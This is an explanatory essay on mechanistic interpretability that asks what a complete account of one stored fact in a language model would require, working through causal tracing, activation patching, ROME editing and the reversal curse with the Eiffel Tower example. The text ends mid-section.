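# What would count as a complete mechanistic explanation of a single stored fact

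## What is a stored fact in a language model, and what would explain it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a reasonably capable model puts most of the probability on "France". The prompt does not mention France, and a model running on its own cannot look the answer up, so the link between the tower and the country must be stored in the numbers that training produced. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the internal workings of neural networks, study how a model stores such a link and uses it to produce the right answer.

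Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is "is in the country of" and the object is France. A fact is stored if the model can produce the object from a prompt that gives the subject and relation but not the object. This definition is based only on the model's output and doesn't specify what inside the model produces it.

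### From the prompt to "France"

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on factual recall, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Unusual names are split into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Pietro Mennea", which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, we count each word of the Eiffel Tower prompt as one token, which gives eight positions, from "The" to "of".

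The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a residual stream: a running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, then

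x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is what the attention heads add and m is what the MLP adds. (The formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalization.) Since layers only ever add, the last vector at any position is the starting vector plus every contribution made along the way, and researchers can examine the contributions one at a time.

Only attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. These comparisons give weights that sum to one, which the head uses to average the value vectors from the same positions. It then adds a transformed version of this average to the residual stream. The vector at "Tower" can therefore reflect the words "The Eiffel Tower" but not the word "country", which comes later. The model computes its prediction from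 the vector at "of", so attention heads have to move information about the tower there from earlier positions.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, which usually produces a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think the model looks facts up in these layers. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealized example, tidier than real models, with the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first MLP matrix responds to the combination of the two names, and the second adds directions in the vector that stand for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Another attention head carries these to the last position. Similarly, an MLP layer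 could respond to "Eiffel" and "Tower" together and add a direction for "in France".

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "of" into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain how a matrix can store a fact using an older construction, the linear associative memory. In this memory, a vector k of length one represents the Eiffel Tower and a vector v represents France. Each entry of the matrix vkᵀ is the product of one number from v and one from k, and multiplying the matrix by k gives v. Adding more matrices of the same kind stores more facts. If the k vectors are all at right angles to one another, each still retrieves exactly its own v. When there are too many facts for the k vectors to all be at right angles, retrieval becomes approximate.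 Even in this simple memory, generally no single entry holds the Eiffel Tower fact, because each entry is a sum over all the facts in the matrix.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. Activations are the vectors the model computes while processing a particular prompt, and they change with each prompt. A model stores a fact in its weights and recalls it through its activations. Beckmann suggests a parallel with the philosophical distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even when thinking of something else, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment.

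A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and their capitals. One copy first saw a set of capitals in five different phrasings, while the other saw the same capitals only as plain statements. Both then received identical training on new capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y", and learned to complete such statements correctly more than 99 percent of the time. But on the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training, the first gave the right capital 97.7 percent of the time and the second never did.

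Weaker learning of the new capitals probably doesn't explain the second copy's failure, because Jang and colleagues could make it answer without changing its weights. They added a single direction to the activation vector immediately before the answer, and accuracy on the failing prompt rose from zero to 92.1 percent. A direction derived from birth years instead of capitals raised it to 91.0 percent. That direction can hardly contain the names of the capitals, so the weights must already have held them.

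Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, report a similar gap in much larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Yet without extended reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of them across differently worded questions, some of which asked for the subject instead of the object. The test looks only at outputs, so "encoded" here means that the model can produce the fact given some suitable prompt. The test doesn't show where in the model the fact is.

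### Ablation and activation patching

To learn which parts of a model matter for "France", researchers interfere with a run and see how the output changes. One method is ablation, which switches off a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. For instance, one could set the MLP outputs at "Tower" to zero for ten consecutive layers, as Geva and colleagues do at the last token of a subject. If the probability of "France" collapses, something in those layers mattered, but it is hard to tell what. The same activations may also carry the information that the text is in English or that the sentence is a statement about a location, and destroying either could ruin the answer too.

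Activation patching is more selective. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The Eiffel Tower prompt can be paired with "The Brandenburg Gate is in the country of", which matches it word for word except for the landmark. The experimenter saves the activations from the Brandenburg Gate prompt, then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt but overwrites, say, the output of one MLP layer at "Tower" with the saved output from "Gate". If the answer shifts from "France" towards "Germany", that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The language and the relation are the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain the shift.

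The choice of partner prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts about the Colosseum, one asking for its city and the other for its country. Patching between these would locate the components that determine which attribute of the landmark the model gives. A component that behaves identically on both prompts will not show up, however important it is. For example, a component that makes the model output some country's name, without determining which country, would not show up in the Brandenburg Gate experiment.

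Patching can go in either direction. Copying Brandenburg Gate activations into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether a component is necessary. If "France" disappears, the model needed the original activation. Copying an Eiffel Tower activation into the Brandenburg Gate run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "France" back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses stricter definitions, under which a component is necessary for a behavior if the behavior disappears without it, and sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. The patching test for sufficiency is weaker because the rest of the model keeps running and supplies everything that the two prompts have in common.

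A component can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose that two attention heads both carry "France" to the last position and that either is enough to produce the answer. Each head is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because overwriting one leaves the answer intact. Suppose instead that one head carries the landmark and another carries the request for a country, and that the partner prompt is "The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of". Restoring only the landmark gives "Paris" and restoring only the request gives "Germany", so both heads are necessary for "France" and neither is sufficient.

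Something like the first case occurs in real models. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over part of another head's work when an experimenter disables that head. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched two models of about eight billion parameters for sets of layers that are enough to process a subject but lose the answer if any layer is removed. For most of the facts they examined, they found at least one alternative set, so a layer that is necessary in one set can be missing from another that also produces the answer.

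The choice of measure also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda patched a medium-sized GPT-2 on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several measures layer by layer. At around layer 17, the probability of the right answer jumps, but the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers grows only modestly. This is because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Someone who saw only the probability curve might conclude that the fact enters at layer 17.

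### Three standards of explanation

A mechanistic explanation of a model's behavior identifies the parts involved, what each does and how they are organized, and shows how together they produce the behavior. The training text probably did mention the Eiffel Tower and France together often, but this is not a mechanistic explanation of the answer "France" because it does not describe anything inside the model. Philosophers of science describe mechanisms in biology in similar terms to these. Interpretability researchers often present a mechanistic explanation as a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim produces the behavior. They test such claims against criteria such as faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

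Researchers differ over how much of this an explanation of a single fact has to supply. Their work suggests three standards.

Under the localization standard, a fact is explained once someone identifies the components that store it. For the Eiffel Tower, the explanation might be that certain MLP layers in the middle of the model store the link to France and act on the vector at "Tower". Meng and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this kind.

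Under the algorithmic standard, an explanation must give the sequence of steps that retrieves the fact, together with tests of those steps. Geva and colleagues give an account of this type. For the Eiffel Tower, it would be roughly that early MLP layers add many attributes of the tower to the vector at "Tower", information about "country" reaches the last position, and attention heads then extract "France" from the vector at "Tower".

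The weight-derivation standard requires deriving the answer from the weights by an argument simpler than running the model. For the Eiffel Tower, this would mean starting from the matrices and showing why they give "France" a higher score than "Italy" or "Germany". The argument must be simpler because running the model also produces "France" from the weights, without explaining anything. Elhage and colleagues attempt something close to this for very small transformers without MLP layers, by converting the weights into readable tables of which words make which next words more likely.

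Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the next. An experimenter could establish that the fact sits in a handful of MLP layers without knowing how the model gets from there to "France" when the prompt asks for a country and to "Paris" when it asks for a city. Hochman and colleagues note that the term "retrieval" itself lacks a clear definition, since it could mean a gradual build-up over many layers or a single point at which the vector holds enough information to yield the answer. Knowing the steps may not be enough either, because the model may well go through the same steps for the Brandenburg Gate and arrive at "Germany". A description that fits both cases equally well does not explain why these particular weights take the Eiffel Tower to "France".

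## Which behaviours must an explanation of one fact cover?

"The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" is one of many prompts that draw on the link between the tower and France. A user could also reword the statement, turn it into a question, ask whether it is true, or ask for the capital of the country where the tower stands. An explanation complete for the first prompt may omit components that the model needs for the others. Anyone who claims to have explained the fact therefore has to say which of these behaviours the explanation covers.

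Whether a model counts as knowing a fact depends heavily on which behaviours are tested. Calderon and colleagues need only one suitable prompt to count a fact as encoded, but they say that a model *knows* a fact only if it answers each of four test questions correctly more than half the time. These questions vary the wording and swap the subject and object.

### Right answers without recall

A model can answer a single prompt correctly without having stored the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model might answer "Sweden" because it has stored Lindgren's birthplace, or because her name looks Swedish.

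One group of test sets, built for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, separates four cases: ordinary text continuation, guesswork, heuristics and exact recall. An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the query, and as a guess if it is there for only one. Three filters check for heuristics. The first tests whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name. The second tests whether the name alone suggests the answer, using the prompt "[name] is a common name in the following country:". The third tests whether the wording alone suggests the answer by replacing the subject with a pronoun, as in "He was born in".

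The exact recall examples are correct and confident, and they pass all three filters. Their subjects have many Wikipedia page views, so the model has probably memorized the facts about them. For the heuristics examples, Saynova and colleagues invented the subjects, so there was nothing to recall. GPT-2 XL still predicted that "Serok Nuvrome" was a citizen of Ukraine, apparently because of the name, and that "Balo Windhair" was a citizen of Canada, apparently because of the prompt's wording.

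Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the model's representation of the subject and restores the original activations piece by piece. Meng and colleagues had used it to argue that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts at the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, only the exact recall examples clearly showed this pattern. For guesswork, the late layers at the last position of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. But averaging over a mix of 330 exact recall examples and 670 guesses and heuristics again produced the mid-layer peak. A researcher who saw only this average would have attributed mid-layer recall to all 1,000 examples, although the guesses and heuristics did not show it by themselves.

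Another test blocked the last position from attending to the subject. The probability of the answer fell by about 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesswork and 7 percent for ordinary text.

This matters for earlier findings because Meng and colleagues selected their examples by accuracy. Saynova and colleagues found that the model could have answered 510 of those 1,209 prompts from the name or the wording. About 365 of the prompts had subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized them, and 172 of these were among the 510. The filters only show that a shortcut was available. A model may associate the name "Astrid Lindgren" with Sweden and also have stored where she was born. Unlike the recall examples, the heuristics examples have unfamiliar subjects, which could account for part of the contrast.

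The Eiffel Tower prompt needs the same scrutiny. The name filter works only for people, though Saynova and colleagues saw signs that the names of other subjects can also reveal the answer. One could check whether the model still answers "France" when the prompt names an invented tower with a French-sounding name, or when the prompt is only "It is in the country of".

### One fact in several phrasings

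Even when the model recalls the fact, the components that matter for one wording may not matter for another. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied "knowledge neurons", the individual units in MLP layers that a localization method identifies as responsible for an answer. If a fixed set of neurons stores a fact, different phrasings should lead to the same set. For each fact, they calculated what share of the neurons found for any phrasing were found for more than one. In LLaMA3-8b, three localization methods all classed the same 77 percent of facts as inconsistent.

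Chen and colleagues also tried erasing facts by setting the weights of these neurons to zero. When they erased the neurons found for one phrasing, the success score on other phrasings was 0.30 for consistent facts but only 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. They conclude that knowledge neurons belong to the query and not to the fact.

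The localization methods may be partly responsible. Even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8b had average overlap scores below 0.2, so the cutoff separates low overlap from very low overlap. For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons scored only 0.34 on the phrasing used to find them, so those neurons evidently did not produce the answer alone. Other researchers had reported neurons that serve the same fact in several languages, which would suggest a common store, but *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) criticizes that work for using a single query per fact, since a model's accuracy can vary greatly between queries.

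In 104 statistical tests on 13 models, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the models answered questions that closely followed the source text and more natural rewordings. Even if a model answers both wordings equally well, it could rely on partly different components for each.

A model's recall of facts it has only just learned can depend much more on format. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes training a 27-billion-parameter model further on new facts in a plain question-and-answer layout. The model answered 78 percent of reworded questions correctly in the same layout, but only 30 percent in the chat template. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorized invented biographies almost perfectly. It then learned to answer questions about half of the people, but answered none correctly about the other half. Varying the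 text of the biographies improved the result.

### One fact in several question formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, carried out a much more detailed study of format. They used five sets of facts, one of which pairs landmarks with countries, and tested each fact in six formats. Adapted to the Eiffel Tower, these are:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
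| Completion | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of |
| Fill in the blank | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of ___. |
| Open question | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? |
| Multiple choice | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? 1) Peru 2) France 3) Japan 4) Italy |
| Negative multiple choice | Which country is the Eiffel Tower NOT in? 1) France 2) Peru |
| Verification | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in France. |

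Their first experiment followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. The model was OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its checkpoints. If every format draws on one store, then a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it has learned to handle. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence and express it as

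E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t. E(f, other) is the first at which it retrieves f in any other format, and E(t) is the first at which it is competent in format t. Suppose the model can complete the Eiffel Tower sentence from checkpoint 10 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 14. It should then pick "France" in the multiple-choice version by checkpoint 14.

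The prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable pairs of fact and format, and for 50.3 percent in a 32-billion-parameter model. Facts that first appeared in a format where the model must produce the answer often carried over to other formats, but this happened much less when the first format only required choosing an answer, perhaps because choosing requires less knowledge of the fact.

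Some of these failures may have causes other than separate storage. Elhelo and colleagues count a model as competent in a format once it reliably retrieves 25 percent of the facts in that format. A model that has only just reached this level may miss many facts because it is still bad at multiple choice.

A further test partly addresses this problem by checking whether formats differ only in general difficulty. If they did, the log-probability of an answer would be the sum of one term for the fact and another for the format. In the final 7B model, 23 percent of the variance came from particular combinations of fact and format, which such a sum cannot capture. This is still indirect evidence about storage, since a model could be bad at reading out particular facts in a particular format.

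Elhelo and colleagues therefore looked inside four other models. For each pair of fact and format, they trained a mask, which selects a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. The training minimized

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + β L(sparsity)

The necessity term rewards a mask if removing the components it selects lowers the probability of the right answer to chance. For sufficiency, copying those components' activations from the original prompt into one where a meaningless string such as "xx" replaces the subject should restore the answer. The specificity term penalizes effects on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats. The sparsity term, weighted by β, keeps the selection small.

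They tested the masks on phrasings held out from training. Their representative example is OLMo-2-7B answering questions about countries' official languages. Removing the selected components cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Copying in the activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost when the subject was replaced. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar pattern, although its smallest drop on a target was 10 percent.

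Elhelo and colleagues first required that the masks for one fact share no components. When they dropped this rule, the masks still barely overlapped. On average, two masks for the same fact shared about 5 percent of the neurons found in either mask, compared with 0.4 percent for neurons chosen at random from the same layers.

Elhelo and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. On the landmark and country facts, removing the components for a format reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in that format by 20 to 72 percent when it answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging components from a different format reduced accuracy by at most 8 percent for direct answers and by 11 to 31 percent for reasoned ones. They infer that reasoning gives the model access to encodings from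 several formats.

The first comparison fits this well. The second is weaker evidence because mask training penalized damage to direct answers in other formats, but not to reasoned answers. Reasoned answers also contain many more words, and the damage could disrupt any of them.

None of these results shows that a mask contains everything the model uses for the fact. Elhelo and colleagues say that a mask may not "fully" encode it, because other parameters may contribute in ways the masks miss. They also leave open how many sets of components encode a fact within one format.

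### Several stored facts or several routes to one?

These results could mean that the model has several stored facts where a person would count one, or that it has one store and reaches it by a different route for each format. Elhelo and colleagues argue against the second reading. Under that reading, damage to the route for multiple choice should affect every fact in that format, and damage to the store should affect the Eiffel Tower fact in every format. They found neither effect when they removed their masks.

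But the specificity term selects against these components. If zeroing a neuron harmed the Eiffel Tower fact in all formats, training would tend to drop that neuron from the mask. The experiment therefore shows that some components matter to one fact in one format, but it can't rule out a shared store as well. The sufficiency test doesn't rule one out either, because the copied activations come from a run with the real subject and could already contain the answer from a shared store in earlier layers. Some researchers report neurons tied to a single entity, which would be natural candidates for part of such a store.

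Even if there is a shared store, some routes are still specific to a fact. Elhelo and colleagues reply that such a route already encodes which fact it serves, so calling it storage or access doesn't change their conclusion. This seems right for the localization standard, because the list of relevant components depends on the format either way. The distinction matters more for the weight-derivation standard. If there is one store, a researcher could show once why the weights link the Eiffel Tower to France and reuse much of the argument for each format, whereas separate stores would require a new derivation for each format.

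The experiment by Jang and colleagues on invented capitals favours the view that there are several routes to one stored fact, at least for differences in phrasing, because a direction derived from birth years was enough to make the failing prompt work. But the experiment used a small model and tested only a change of wording, so it doesn't rule out separate encodings for multiple-choice and open questions in larger models.

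A more direct test would be to change the answer in a proposed shared store from "France" to "Italy". If the answer changed to "Italy" in every format, that would be good evidence for a single store. If it changed in only some, an explanation of the fact would have to cover the others separately.

### The reversal curse

The same question comes up when a prompt gives the object and asks for the subject. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then produced the right name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When they trained it on statements with the name first and then asked for the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so there was no sign of even a weak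 association in reverse. Models can easily reverse such a statement when it appears in the prompt.

The reversal curse also seems to affect facts about real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

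Training can remove much of a model's difficulty with reversed facts without merging the two directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used methods that train a model to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. On a simple artificial dataset, this raised accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to almost 100 percent. But accuracy fell to zero again if the training never hid the subject, so the model had to practise predicting the subject to answer in reverse.

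Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared activations inside the MLP layers and found that a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier also could not reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. They interpret this as evidence that the fact and its reverse are separate entries, but note that they tested only for linear structure and could have missed a more complicated link. Some distance is expected anyway, because they took the activations just before the model produced the object in one case and the subject in the other.

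Calderon and colleagues favour the view that a model stores a fact once but has difficulty recalling it in reverse. Most of the models they tested did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did clearly worse when they could choose it from a list. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions. However, a model could also choose the right answer using only the forward fact. If the question is "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" and Tom Cruise is one of the options, the model could recall who Tom Cruise's mother is and check whether the name matches.

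Whether the reverse counts as the same fact also depends on the relation. "Paris is the capital of France" has a natural reverse because France has one capital. But "Name a landmark in France" has many right answers, so answering "the Louvre" doesn't show that a model failed to recall anything about the Eiffel Tower. A fairer reverse test for the Eiffel Tower would be to ask whether France contains it.

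### Inferences that use the fact

Naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands requires two facts, one linking the tower to France and another linking France to Paris. A model can have both and still fail to combine them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on chains of facts that they knew individually. With reasoning switched off, they answered only 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions from memory. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered at least 94 percent of questions with up to three steps.

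The order of the layers may be part of the reason. In a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If the layers that link France to Paris come before those that link the Eiffel Tower to France, the model retrieves "France" too late to use it to look up the capital. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) argues that transformers therefore seem to need copies of the same facts in different layers. On this view, a model could store "the capital of France is Paris" once for direct questions and again, in later layers, for questions that refer to France through a landmark.

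Facts can also support looser inferences. Suppose that further training teaches a model to answer "crab" for some landmarks in France and "snail" for some in Germany. If the model uses its stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, it should then answer "crab" for the tower, even if the further training never mentioned it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) describes similar experiments and distinguishes "active" facts, which the model generalizes from in this way, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. Facts tended to be active when, before the further training, a linear classifier could read the answer from the model's representation of the subject.

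A fact can be used in an unlimited number of inferences, so an explanation that had to cover all of them could never be complete. It is more reasonable to require that an explanation cover a stated range of prompts, including those on which the model fails. For the Eiffel Tower, the range should include controls for guessing. It should also include several phrasings and question formats, because the evidence suggests that the model can use different components for different ones. Two-step questions could reasonably be explained separately, since they also depend on a second fact and on the model's ability to combine the two.

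## Does finding where a fact is stored explain it?

Under the localization standard, identifying the components that store the link between the Eiffel Tower and France is enough to explain it. Researchers support claims about where a fact is stored mainly by interfering with activations to see which ones matter for the answer, and by changing weights to see whether the answer changes. Meng and colleagues did both in 2022, and many later researchers have built on their methods or disputed what the results mean.

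### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and the experimenter saves all the activations. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel" and "Tower" before the first layer. This obscures which subject the prompt names, so the probability of "France" falls. In the third run, the experimenter adds the same noise but restores the clean run's vector at one position in one layer. If the probability of "France" rises again, the restored vector carried information about the tower that later layers could use.

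The size of the recovery is called the indirect effect. For position i and layer ℓ it is

IE(i, ℓ) = P(France, with noise and x(i, ℓ) restored) − P(France, with noise)

Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of where restoring a vector helps.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to 8.5 percent. Restoring a single vector helped most in two regions. One was the final layers at the last position of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which here is "Tower". Restoring the vector there at layer 15 of 48 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points.

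The vector at "Tower" contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result alone doesn't show which components matter. Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer's output usually had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points and attention outputs by 1.6.

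They also restored a vector at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. This suggests that the MLPs in between turn the identity of the subject into information the model can use to answer.

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in an encoding of the subject and output memorized properties of it, which attention later copies to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

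The map is fairly coarse. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, and some facts don't follow the average pattern. When the subject was "Windows Media Player", the decisive activations were at "Windows", not "Player". As the previous section described, Saynova and colleagues found the usual pattern clearly only for facts that the model had probably memorized. The noise also removes more than the landmark's identity. It may even remove the information that the Eiffel Tower is a building, so a restored vector could help partly by supplying that information.

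### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Causal tracing measures activations, but a stored fact is in the weights. To test the weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes one matrix in one MLP layer. In their example, the edit changes the model's output for the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, and the same procedure could change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome.

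ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP layer, W, as a linear associative memory, as described in the first section. W's input vector at "Tower" acts as the key, and its output vector acts as the value. Editing the fact takes three steps.

1. The experimenter runs the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the vectors that W receives at "Tower". This gives the key, k\*.
2. An optimization procedure searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at "Tower". The procedure also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
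3. The experimenter replaces W with a new matrix, Ŵ, that turns k\* into v\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. The matrix C summarizes the keys the layer receives on Wikipedia text, and using its inverse minimizes the edit's effect on the layer's other outputs in the least-squares sense. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row. It still generally changes almost every entry of W, which has about ten million entries in GPT-2 XL.

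Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that they compiled. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects. For example, an edit to the Eiffel Tower should not change the model's answers about other landmarks in Paris.

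| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME changed the answer as reliably as fine-tuning did, with much less damage to similar subjects. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. They carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at around layer 18, within the region that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this agreement between editing and tracing as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

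In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made the Eiffel Tower edit in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and the edited model's top prediction became "Rome". They then used a transcoder to compare the model before and after the edit. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Although MEMIT targets the representation of the subject, the features that disappeared were concentrated in layers 15 to 25 at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

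Friedman and Song made 500 other edits. After an edit, about 14 percent of the active features had strengthened by more than the 99th percentile of changes on control prompts. Editing one association evidently affects many other parts of the computation, and the strengthened features do not necessarily store the fact.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

If a layer stores the link between the tower and its location, changing that link should change the answer. But if an edit elsewhere would have worked at least as well, a successful edit to that layer is not good evidence that it stored the fact.

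Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers, then used ROME to edit the fact at nine of them. They measured success mainly by the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. If tracing locates the stored fact, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there.

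ROME was not better at editing a fact at a given layer when tracing showed a larger effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and over 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last.

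Such high scores leave little variation for tracing to predict, which could partly explain this result. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on rephrased prompts and when they used other editing methods. They also tried tasks that seem closer to storage, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already had. Across all of these, tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percent of the variation. It helped most when the editing task closely imitated causal tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

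These findings are compatible with those of Meng and colleagues, who compared averages. Averaged over many facts, edits can work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects, even if a particular fact is no easier to edit in the layer where its own tracing effect is largest.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a large enough push towards "Rome" from one layer could outweigh small contributions towards "Paris" from several others. ROME sets v\* so that the model will answer "Rome", whatever the other layers add.

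They still defend causal tracing as a way to find where activations carry factual information, which they say is a different question from where best to intervene. Tracing highlighted the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. Successful edits at many layers also fit Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact. But if edits succeed in layers that did not store the original fact, their success can't confirm that a particular layer stores the Eiffel Tower fact, and that claim needs other evidence.

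### How an edit can create a link that was not there

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) connects ROME to a problem with activation patching. Instead of copying a whole activation vector from one run to another, researchers sometimes copy only its component along one direction, hoping to find the direction that represents, say, which landmark the prompt names. The result can be an illusion, because the patch can change the answer even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it.

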